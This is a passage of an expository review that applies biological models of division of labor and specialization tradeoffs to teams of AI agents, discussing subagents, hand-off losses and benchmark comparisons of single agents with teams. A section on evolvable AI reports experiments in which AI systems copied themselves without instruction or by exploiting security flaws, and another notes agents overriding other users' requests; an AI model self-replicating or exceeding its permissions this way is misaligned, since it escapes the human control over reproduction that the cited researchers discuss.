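None of these experiments shows which of the three routes led to specialization: accelerating returns, differences between members, or opposite changes that reinforce each other. Cooper and colleagues propose microbial experiments to distinguish them. Researchers would first have to confirm that helpers and reproducers divide labor and that cooperation reduces reproduction, and then adjust how much the two types cooperate.

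Differences between members are the easiest to detect in principle. Suppose one cell in the 50-cell branching group described earlier raises its survival effort by a small amount x. With linear returns and cells giving away 60% of their viability, group fitness rises by 0.10x if that cell has two neighbors but falls by 0.15x if it has three.

The other two routes are harder to tell apart. The table compares a four-cell ring with a fully pooled pair. The ring has a linear tradeoff and gives away two thirds of its viability. The pair has a convex tradeoff, with yields proportional to effort to the power of 1.5. Fitness is relative to a group in which every cell divides its effort evenly.

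| Helpers' survival effort | Reproducers' survival effort | Ring, straight tradeoff | Pooled pair, convex tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Both groups lose fitness if only the helpers change and gain if both types change in opposite directions. An experiment that varied the two behaviors together would therefore find a benefit from reciprocal specialization in both groups, even though only the pair has a convex tradeoff. When only the helpers change, the loss grows steeply in the ring but levels off in the pair. This difference is a good reason to follow Cooper and colleagues' advice to test at least three levels of each behavior. Measuring how much viability a single cell produces at each level of effort would test the tradeoff more directly.

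The laboratory studies described here do not meet these requirements. Bernardes and colleagues compared isolates that differed in many ways, Herron and colleagues changed the environment and selected for size, and in the *Pseudomonas* experiment persistence and cell number both evolved, with neither set by the researchers. If researchers applied Cooper and colleagues' design to species with a long history of specialization, they would also again lack the ancestors for comparison. Lineages that evolve a division of labor in the laboratory would be better subjects because researchers could compare them with stored samples of their ancestors.

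## What would make the tradeoff convex for AI subagents

Teams of AI agents can fit the basic model if their members divide limited effort between two kinds of work and pool the results. It is less clear whether their tradeoffs are convex.

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as web search or code execution, in a loop until it finishes a task. Several agents working together form a multi-agent system, according to a definition from the AI company Anthropic quoted on Willison's blog. Often an orchestrating agent splits a task into parts and gives each part to a subagent. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, describes support for this arrangement in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each subagent has its own instructions, a short list of permitted tools, and its own context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can consider at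 once. The orchestrating agent receives the subagent's result but not the reasoning behind it. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, which *SemaClaw* (2026) describes as an underappreciated benefit.

It isn't obvious what counts as one member. *Dalek* (2026) points out that whoever deploys a system decides whether two running copies of the same model and prompt are one agent or two. For the tradeoff model, the natural unit is a running instance with its own context window, because each instance has its own limit on what it can do.

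### What could stand for viability and fecundity

In an AI collective, the counterpart to viability is the work that keeps the collective performing, such as completing tasks, checking results and maintaining shared files. The counterpart to fecundity is the work that produces new agents or versions, such as starting subagents, writing their instructions and training a successor model.

By this definition, many systems already have a reproductive division of labor. *MS-Eval* describes a system in which only the main agent has the tools to create other agents, so the subagents are sterile. But a designer withheld those tools, so the subagents' sterility doesn't show that a convex tradeoff makes it worthwhile.

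Multiplying viability by fecundity makes sense if a collective fails when either is missing. Some pairs of jobs don't depend on each other this way. For example, an operator might receive a separate payment for each job and care only about the total. A strongly convex tradeoff such as √v + √b = 1 still favors specialists in that case, but the best pair of subagents would both do whichever job pays more.

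Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares agents with cells in more detail. The trained model corresponds to the genome, the instructions and retrieved documents to the chemical marks that turn genes on or off, and a role such as coder or reviewer to a cell type. A team that runs on one model therefore resembles a clonal colony. Banu also lists ways agents differ from cells. Starting an agent takes few resources and is reversible, and an agent keeps its role for as long as it runs, so changing roles means starting a new agent. The paper is mainly about reliability and control, not the shape of a tradeoff.

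### Evolution or a division of tasks

The comparison with biology could mean that agents reproduce, with inheritance and selection, or only that they divide two tasks between them.

For real evolution, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later agents.
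- Something makes these vary, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, benchmarks or market performance favor some variants over others.
- The agents can act on their environment, for example through a browser or cloud services.

An ordinary coding assistant that starts subagents has the first and last properties. But if its subagents disappear when the task ends and leave nothing for later agents to inherit, selection has no lineage to act on.

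Some experimental systems come closer. In *Code Is the Body* (2026), software can create a descendant by copying an agent's code into a new repository. It gives the descendant a name and a mission, records its parent, and completes the birth only if the inherited tests pass. *The Ann Arbor Architecture for Agent-Oriented Programming* (2025) proposes that an agent could reproduce by splitting its memory in two when the memory grows too large. *Machine Zygote* (2026) separates germline from soma and tests whether two parental germlines can jointly determine how a newborn agent behaves before it learns anything. However, separating inherited information from the body that develops from it is different from dividing a group into members that reproduce and members that help.

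Biologists who apply evolutionary theory to AI have mostly asked whether AI lineages could become dangerous. In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They recommend that people keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

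The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that current AI development resembles domestication because people choose the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. *The Selfish Machine* likewise concludes that AI systems could gravely endanger society if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. Müller and colleagues answer in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong, since tests of behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws, although they accept that evolution did not produce this behavior.

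The tradeoff model fits the breeder scenario better than an open ecosystem. It assumes selection acts between groups, not within them, which is roughly what happens when a developer keeps or discards whole teams according to their results. In an open ecosystem, a subagent that copied itself instead of working for its team could spread while harming its team. The model would then no longer predict sterile helpers, even with a convex tradeoff.

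The HUN-REN Centre notes that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits, whereas a somatic cell's experience is lost when the cell dies. If a subagent's notes help train the next version, the subagent contributes to heredity without creating any agents, so the distinction between germ and soma becomes less clear.

In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could one day form a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. The idea is speculative. Like other symbioses, such a partnership could gain from a division of labor even without accelerating returns.

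The second meaning applies to most deployed systems. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says developers often handle coordination by hardcoding roles. *Cognition spaces* (2026) observes that artificial agents in general also get their objectives from outside. Designers of these systems can use the tradeoff model as a guide, but it doesn't predict what will evolve. The two jobs could be unrelated to survival or reproduction, such as writing code and reviewing it.

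Training can also determine the roles in place of a designer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) rewards a whole team for its results and uses the reward to train one model that decides which roles to fill with copies of itself. In software tasks, the model learned to fill fewer building roles and more lead and checking roles. If training finds the best arrangement, the tradeoff model might predict the outcome, even though no agent leaves descendants. But a change in the mix of roles doesn't show that specialists do better than generalists would. Roles can also develop without a designer's plan or such training. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) describes a simulated society of agents in which explorers, builders and maintainers appeared without anyone assigning those roles.

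### What is scarce when copying is cheap

A tradeoff exists only if something is scarce. For a single agent, the scarce resource may be its context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that complex work can involve hundreds of documents and tool calls, which quickly exceed what one agent can hold. Processing tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, takes computing time and money. A model also has a limited number of trained parameters, the values that store what it has learned.

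Agents are much easier to copy than cells. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* points out that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer with enough computation to train a model can run many copies at once. But each copy still uses tokens, and the main benefit of extra copies is speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that using ten times as many agents achieves only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

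Being able to copy agents easily removes the tradeoff only if the budget is unlimited, because under a fixed budget each new agent leaves less for the others.

Easy copying also doesn't change the curvature. If the same effort starts 100 agents instead of one, every fecundity on the curve becomes 100 times as large. This stretches the graph sideways, but a chord that lay above the curve still lies above it. The best number of members in each role can change, however. If one orchestrating agent can start more subagents than the budget can support, a second orchestrator adds little, just as extra reproductive cells add little when nutrients are limited.

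### What bends the curve towards specialists

**Set-up overhead.** An agent usually needs instructions and tool descriptions before it can start work. Suppose these take up 20% of the context window for each role. A specialist has 80% left for its job. A generalist with two roles has 60% left, or 30% for each job, whereas a linear tradeoff would allow 40% for each. If output is proportional to the remaining space and a pair's score is its total output on one job times its total output on the other, two specialists score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and two generalists score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This resembles the initial cost of reproduction in algae, except that both roles require set-up. The effect shrinks if agents can look up instructions when they need them, or if the instructions fill only a small part of the window.

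Material from one task can interfere with another when both share a context. *CORPGEN* (2026), a system of simulated office workers, uses subagents to prevent this "contamination". If an agent makes extra mistakes in both jobs when it alternates between them, an even split yields less than half of each specialist's output.

**Limited parameters.** *Scaling LLM Agents Requires Asymptotic Analysis with LLM Primitives* (2025) considers the case where the size a model needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks it can do. A generalist for two tasks would then be twice as large as a specialist, and each step would take twice as much computation. On the same computing budget, it would complete half as many steps in total, or a quarter as many on each task if it divided them evenly. An even split on the curve √v + √b = 1 also gives a quarter of the maximum for each.

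The result depends heavily on how much larger the generalist is assumed to be. If the two tasks need mostly the same knowledge, it might have to be only 10% larger than a specialist. It would then complete about 45% as many steps on each task as a specialist, close to the 50% that a linear tradeoff would give. Using models that activate only some of their parameters at each step would also reduce the generalist's disadvantage.

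**Switching between jobs.** An agent that changes jobs may have to reload instructions or reread files. As in Goldsby's simulations, the loss depends on how often it switches, so it is small if the agent can finish one job before starting the other. Software can also avoid much of the loss by pausing a job, saving its context and resuming later, but a system with a separate saved context for each job is hard to distinguish from a pair of specialists.

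Practice produces accelerating returns if each attempt at a task makes the next one more productive. A foraging wasp that learns where to find food keeps this advantage to herself. But an AI agent's lessons can go into shared notes or into the training of a model that every copy uses, and then all members improve, whoever practiced. Practice therefore favors specialists only when the lessons stay with the member that learned them. Training for a particular role can also favor specialists if it makes a model better at that role and worse at others.

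### What bends the curve towards generalists

Extra computation often has diminishing returns. Suppose the first 1,000 tokens give an agent a 50% chance of solving a problem, and another 1,000 raise the chance to 75%. If each of two jobs consists of one problem, an agent that splits 2,000 tokens evenly has a 50% chance at each job. A specialist that spends all 2,000 on one job has a 75% chance at that job and no chance at the other. Two specialists, one for each job, therefore average 37.5% per job, which is less than the generalist's 50%, so the tradeoff is concave.

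This argument works only if problems are scarce. If each job contains many similar problems, a specialist can spend 1,000 tokens on each problem and solve twice as many when its budget doubles. The tradeoff is then linear, even though thinking longer about any one problem has diminishing returns.

Skills that transfer between tasks also help generalists. Banu cites a study by Ma and colleagues, who trained a model on five coding skills, including editing, writing tests and reviewing. Training on all five together improved results by an average of 18.7% over training for particular tasks. A developer who split these skills among five separately trained models would lose this benefit.

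But a model with general training can still play a specialized role, because agents can specialize through context, trained parameters, or both. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can often build effective teams by giving agents task-specific information, without further training. If one general model fills every role, interference during training and the limit on parameters are not reasons to split the work by role. The remaining reasons concern what each instance has to read and remember. Role instructions may also change what agents do without making them better at it, since *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) finds that roles produce specialization but not a better first answer.

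### Why long contexts are a different problem

Models often make more mistakes as their contexts grow longer, which is a reason to divide work among agents, but not necessarily by role. Suppose two agents have to process 100 invoices and 100 contracts, and their error rate depends only on how much they have already read. Specialization then has no advantage, because each agent reads 100 documents whether it takes all of one type or half of each.

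Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, count a single agent that clears its context between separate branches of a task as a divided system, and they call the second agent "incidental".

Clearing the context can even make the tradeoff concave. In an illustration by Anchan and Sen, an agent works through a ledger, and its chance of failing on an entry rises from about 1% at the start to 19% at the hundredth entry. By their formula, an agent that processes 100 entries in one context gets about 90 right. If it instead processes 50 entries from one ledger, clears its context, and processes 50 from another, it gets about 47 right in each. That is more than the 45 on a straight line between two specialists. (This counts each entry separately, whereas Anchan and Sen's task succeeds only if every step does.)

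A specialist could also clear its context halfway through. But it would then need a summary of the first half, while an agent that moves to an unrelated ledger would not. The result therefore depends on how much information the summary loses.

### Hand-offs

Hand-off losses reduce how much of a member's output the rest of the group can use. They are separate from the shape of the tradeoff curve, which describes what that member can produce. In a colony, flagella move every cell without a message. Agents have to write down what they have learned for others to read, and information can be lost at either step.

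Anchan and Sen define the "handoff tax" as the reliability an agent loses when it starts from a summary instead of the full record, after accounting for the benefit of a shorter context. They write it as h, and each handoff multiplies the chance of success by e^(−h). With h = 0.02, one handoff reduces that chance by about 2%, and ten reduce it by about 18%.

They also discuss other researchers' proofs that delegation can't beat a single decision maker with the same information. A message between agents can't contain more information about a task than its sender had. These proofs assume that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly or has unlimited capacity. In Anchan and Sen's model, too, a single agent never loses if its accuracy doesn't depend on the length of its context. Such an agent doesn't face one of the scarcities that could create a tradeoff.

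When accuracy does fall with length, a chain of fresh agents eventually becomes more reliable. If each step adds a constant amount d to the logarithmic loss (the negative logarithm of the chance of success), the best number of steps per agent in a long task is about

√(2h/d).

For the ledger, d is 0.002 and h is 0.02, so each agent should process four or five entries. If agents handed off after every entry, the chain would beat a single agent only on ledgers of 22 entries or more. All these agents do the same job, so the formula determines how finely to divide the work, not whether to specialize.

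Longer messages do not always reduce the loss, because the recipient has more to read. In Anchan and Sen's model, a summary should grow until the information saved by another token is worth no more than the accuracy lost by reading it. *AOrchestra* (2026) similarly reports better results when the orchestrating agent selects what to pass on than when it passes on everything or nothing.

A hand-off can also help, because the second agent may catch the first one's mistakes. If a checker would normally catch 80% of errors, but half of the errors have a cause that also affects the checker, Anchan and Sen's formula gives an effective catch rate of 40%. Agents that run on the same model may well share many blind spots. This benefit doesn't require specialized roles, because two generalists could check each other's work.

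### How much loss can specialists afford?

In a simple example that combines curvature with hand-off losses, two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and effort x on a task produces x^a. The pair's score is the product of its total outputs on the two tasks. If each agent specializes in a different task, the pair produces 1 unit on each but loses a share c of its score in hand-offs, which leaves 1 − c.

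A generalist puts half its effort into each task and produces (1/2)^a on both. Two generalists therefore produce 2^(1 − a) on each task and score 4^(1 − a), assuming that they combine their work without loss. Specialists win if

1 − c > 4^(1 − a).

Sometimes it makes more sense to count finished items. If one task is writing code and the other is reviewing it, an operator may care only about the number of reviewed changes. Specialists finish 1 − c, where c is now the share of finished items they lose, and generalists finish 2^(1 − a). The table shows the largest loss at which specialists still match generalists under each measure.

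| Exponent a | Product of the two outputs | Finished items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | Specialists never win | Specialists never win |
| 1.05 | 7% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 24% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |

With a = 1.2, specialists can lose up to about 24% of the product, but only 13% of finished items, and still match generalists. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as output before deciding how much loss is acceptable. At a = 1, any loss makes generalists the better choice.

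The more roles the work is divided into, the less can be lost at each hand-off before specialists do worse than generalists. Suppose every item passes through k roles, with k − 1 hand-offs, and compare k specialists with k generalists that each finish their own items. With a = 1.2, two specialists can lose 13% at their one hand-off. Four specialists can lose about 9% at each of three hand-offs, and ten can lose about 5% at each of nine.

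### Measuring a and c

To measure a, researchers could give an agent one job and vary its token budget. If doubling the budget raises correct results from 40 to 92, output has increased 2.3-fold, so the exponent a is about 1.2. They should test at least three budgets, because one exponent may not describe the whole range.

This test would miss any interference between the jobs, which appears only when one agent does both. A more direct test compares an agent that splits its budget evenly between the jobs with a specialist that has the same total budget. If the generalist produces a share r of the specialist's output on each job, the effective exponent is −log₂ r. For example, an r of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1, and 0.435 gives 1.2. If r differs between the two jobs, a single exponent isn't enough, and researchers should compare the two arrangements directly.

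To measure c, researchers could stop an agent partway through a task and continue in two ways, once with the full record and once with a fresh agent and a summary. Directly comparing success rates would underestimate the loss from the hand-off, because the fresh agent also benefits from a shorter context. Anchan and Sen, who used paired runs of this kind, correct for this by first measuring how a single agent's accuracy changes with context length. For specialists, the test should also include hand-offs between roles, since a reviewer may need different information than a second coder would.

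Both measurements should use the same model and the same total number of tokens. Otherwise, a team of specialists could do better just because it used more computation. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) already cites the general evolutionary theory of specialization by Rueffler and colleagues.

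## Measured comparisons of specialist and generalist agents

Experiments on AI agents have tested several possible advantages of specialists, but have seldom tested the curvature of the tradeoff. Specialists can avoid interfering with one another, an advantage the basic model leaves out.

### Two cooks and one pot

In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks deliver soups as fast as they can. They expected the cooks to specialize when the two couldn't do the same subtask at once, for example because the kitchen had only one pot or a narrow passage.

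Their formula adapts Amdahl's law, a rule for how much extra processors speed up a computation. Let f(i) be the share of the total time that subtask i takes, and let Bᵢ be the number of agents that can do it at once. Adding an Nth agent speeds up the subtask by the factor

sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ)/min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

and the whole task by

S = 1/Σ(f(i)/sᵢ).

Suppose cooking in the pot takes half the time needed to make a soup. With two agents and two pots, sᵢ is 2 for every subtask, so S = 2 and the second agent doubles the output. With one pot, sᵢ is 1 for cooking and 2 for everything else, so S = 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33. The lower S is, the more specialization the theory predicts.

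To measure specialization, the researchers compared how often the two agents performed each of seven actions, such as picking up onions or serving soup. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both agents perform the actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no actions in common.

In the first experiment, agents learned by trial and error in 3,200 kitchens. About 75% of the pairs became specialists, with a divergence of at least 0.5. Specialization fell as S rose, with a correlation of −0.49. A statistical model based on S classified pairs as specialists or generalists with 74% accuracy, about the same as always guessing "specialist".

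Larger kitchens also produced more specialists, which made the first result harder to interpret, so the second experiment kept every kitchen at five squares by five. The correlation strengthened to −0.67. The statistical model was now right 91% of the time, whereas guessing "specialists" for every pair would have been right 58% of the time. This is much better evidence for the formula than the first experiment provided.

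A third experiment gave the agents more situations to learn about without enlarging the floor. The agents specialized more, even where generalists should in theory have been faster. A narrow role is probably easier to learn, so trained agents don't always settle into the best roles.

These experiments measure congestion rather than the curvature of the tradeoff between cooking and serving. Even if each cook faced a straight tradeoff alone in the kitchen, two generalists would lose time when they needed the same pot. The basic model excludes this effect because it adds up individual contributions. S predicts how much a second generalist adds, but not how many soups two specialists would deliver, and a single pot limits them too. The formula also assumes that switching between subtasks takes no time, which excludes one of the more likely causes of a convex tradeoff.

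### One agent or a team?

Most researchers working with language models have compared a team of agents with a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent teams, agents work separately and the system joins their answers. In the centralized teams, an orchestrating agent assigns subtasks and checks the results. The table gives average success rates.

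| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |

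Using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all benchmarks and team structures. Teams did well in finance because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing.

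Kim and colleagues also report that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but the statistical evidence weakens once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The only effect that remains clear is that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams.

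The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per trial, but they also report that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralized teams. Overall success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%), so the per-token figure can be right only if the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the gain in finance, but the losses in planning occurred despite it.

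Kim and colleagues varied which agents communicate, not how specialized they are, so their results mainly measure coordination overhead and the benefits of working in parallel. The results don't show that the financial specialists did better than an equally well-organized team of generalists would have.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, come closer to that comparison. They gave four models questions that require combining several facts, and limited the number of reasoning tokens. One team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic, each with a quarter of the budget, and another agent combined their work. In a second team, similar workers each answered the question independently, and a judge picked the best answer.

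| Thinking tokens | One agent | Team with roles | Team of similar workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The team with roles beat the team of similar workers at every budget shown, but by only 0.3 percentage points at the largest. Roles may not be the reason, because the similar workers' answers were more random by design and their judge had to choose one, whereas the other team could merge several.

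The single agent had the highest average in every row, and the budget didn't count the extra instructions that teams have to read. Some models were exceptions. With 5,000 tokens on the harder set of questions, two debating copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for one copy. A prompt that encouraged the single copy to think longer raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

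Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that the agents received. When they replaced 70% of it with random words or blanks, a team of agents working in sequence did better than a single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. Teams therefore seem to help when good information is hard to tell from bad, and not whenever a context is long.

Their records also show some losses along the chain. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a chain. In 23 of these (19%), the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. Single agents lost answers the same way in 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right, so hand-offs can't account for all of the loss.

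### Roles without separate agents

Having separate roles might improve a team's work even if assigning them to different agents doesn't. Li (2026) tested this in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* by rewriting the roles of three small teams as instructions for one agent. For example, a team of three that broke down, solved and checked math problems became a single agent that did all three steps in one response. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

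The single agent scored 92% on math problems, compared with the team's 94%, and 88% on questions requiring several facts, compared with 84%. Both scored 100% on programming, but this test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average. Even though the teams had the larger budget, the agent apparently lost little by doing every job itself when there were only three or four roles.

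Li's method works only if the agents share a model and a history and can take turns. It can't replace a team whose members hold private information, need to disagree, or work independently in parallel.

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single executor. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for each role in the team, and the system kept improvements. The single executor's instructions evolved in the same way, with the same total number of model calls for the search. All the agents ran on the same small model, which had 7 billion parameters and didn't change.

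On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team completed 103 and the single agent completed 101, a difference well within chance. The team made 32 model calls per task and the single agent made 18. On a shopping benchmark, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent scored 0.245, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

The search evolved empty instructions for the planner and critic, and the critic never changed the executor's decision, so the team in effect became a single agent again. Dylan and colleagues suggest that a small model has little capacity for distinct roles, and that the team's extra calls left it with fewer chances to evolve. Their result might not hold for stronger models.

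*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested professional labels on GPT-4o-mini agents and found that an agent with a label did no better than one without. Giving the agent a tool specific to its role helped only when the tool constrained how the agent worked.

### Giving each role to a different model

Group members that already differ can gain from specializing without a convex tradeoff, and the same seems true of language models. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried every pairing of four models as planner and executor on five benchmarks. They compared each mixed pair with a combination of single-model teams that costs the same. For example, if one team solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 60% at $3, sending half the tasks to each solves 50% at an average of $2, so a mixed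 pair costing $2 per task must solve more than 50% to show a gain.

This resembles the chord test for curvature, except that the line joins two single-model teams instead of two specialists. The results depended strongly on which model planned and which executed. In software engineering, GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor beat the equally expensive combination of their single-model teams by 44 percentage points. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8 points below that combination. Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor scored 36 points below the equivalent combination for those models. On financial questions, where the four models had similar scores, mixing them made almost no difference.

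The gains of 44 points and losses of 36 are the extremes of 60 mixed pairs, so chance probably exaggerates them. The pattern still fits the earlier example of two cells with different strengths, which do well or badly depending on which role each takes. As in digger wasps, the two jobs also use different amounts of resources. The executor typically cost six times as much as the planner, mainly because it had to read the results from its tools, so using a cheaper model as the executor saved a lot of money.

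A team can also fail to use the differences among its members. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when they were told who the expert was. The agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams compromised more. Pooling failed because weak members diluted the expert's strength instead of benefiting from it.

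Agents can also do worse when they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups that shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four of their environments, one agent serving everyone got better results for the group than a separate agent for each person. Some agents stalled or overrode other users' requests. Appointing a leader and stating priorities helped when agents shared a budget. These losses come from poor coordination and conflicting loyalties, so they are more relevant to groups of unrelated cells than to clonal ones.

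### Interference between jobs

If doing two jobs makes an agent worse at both, the tradeoff becomes more convex. Li measured one form of this effect by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of 5 to 200 skills and asking them to pick the right one for a task. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

Similar skills caused most of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, the models made no mistakes. Adding one similar skill for each original, such as computing an average alongside computing a sum, reduced accuracy by 7 to 30%, and adding two reduced it by 17 to 63%. Lengthening each skill's instructions from about 30 to about 300 tokens had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that set-up overhead matters less than confusion between jobs.

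These results give a rough estimate of curvature. Li's fitted formula for GPT-4o-mini makes accuracy proportional to

1/(1 + (n/91.8)^1.72),

where n is the number of skills. Suppose two jobs require 50 skills each. A specialist with 50 skills picks correctly about 72% of the time and a generalist with 100 about 45%. If output depends only on effort and on picking the right skill, a generalist that divides its effort evenly produces 0.5 × 45/72, or 0.31, of a specialist's output on each job. This corresponds to an exponent a of about 1.7, well into the convex range. If each job requires only 10 skills, the exponent is about 1.07, and specialists could afford to lose only about 5% of finished items in hand-offs.

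However, a generalist can avoid much of this interference by choosing a category first and then a skill within it, which improved accuracy in Li's tests. It then chooses from short lists, as a specialist does, without a hand-off. Both models also date from 2024, so newer ones may handle longer lists.

Training can cause interference as well. *Multi²* (2026) describes a team in which each role has its own adapter, a small set of trained parameters added to a shared model. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks, performance fell markedly when all roles shared one adapter. This suggests that the roles interfere with each other when they share parameters, though separate adapters may have done better only because they added more parameters in total. But in the study that Banu cites, training on five programming skills together improved results. Whether specialist models beat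 general ones therefore seems to depend on how much the skills have in common.

### How many agents?

Larger teams spend more effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. But when they varied the team size directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, so there is no single limit.

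*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. But total tokens kept rising as teams grew, and an agent can use few tokens by doing little work, so this doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

Much larger teams can succeed at tasks that divide well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using general tools and a shared database. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents completed the first such proof in August 2026, using about six billion output tokens over 11 days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model took 30 hours. The model and the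 tools changed along with the team size, so the ninefold increase in speed doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed.

The work in the August run involved several roles. According to Anthropic's technical report, agents wrote mathematical statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that others could find and reuse it. Pooling results works unusually well here because once software has checked a proof, any agent can build on it without reading how another agent found it.

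### Agents that build their successors

Self-improving coding agents are the AI systems most like organisms that reproduce. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, which creates a new agent by changing its own code. The system tests the new agent on a programming benchmark, then adds it to an archive or discards it. Later parents come from the archive, so the archive grows into a family tree.

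An agent's benchmark score can stand for viability, and the quality of its descendants for fecundity. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher score will also be better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a programming task. If so, viability and fecundity rise together and there is no tradeoff.

Wang and colleagues questioned the assumption later in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that they found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement. They therefore judged an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls their measure clade-level metaproductivity. The following invented example shows how it can change which agent looks better:

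| Agent | Its own tasks solved | Its descendants' tasks solved | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 90 of 200 | 50% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 60% |

Selection based only on agents' own scores would make A the next parent, while selection based on clades would make it B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds some randomness to this choice. For each clade, it draws a plausible success rate from a range that is wider when there are fewer results, then expands the clade with the highest draw. It can therefore still choose a promising lineage with little data.

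The mismatch doesn't establish a tradeoff. A tradeoff means that, among the best possible agents, those with higher scores have worse descendants. Agents A and B could be exceptions in an archive where better programmers usually have better descendants. Unless the correlation is perfect, there will be some mismatches, for example because one agent's code happens to be easier to modify.

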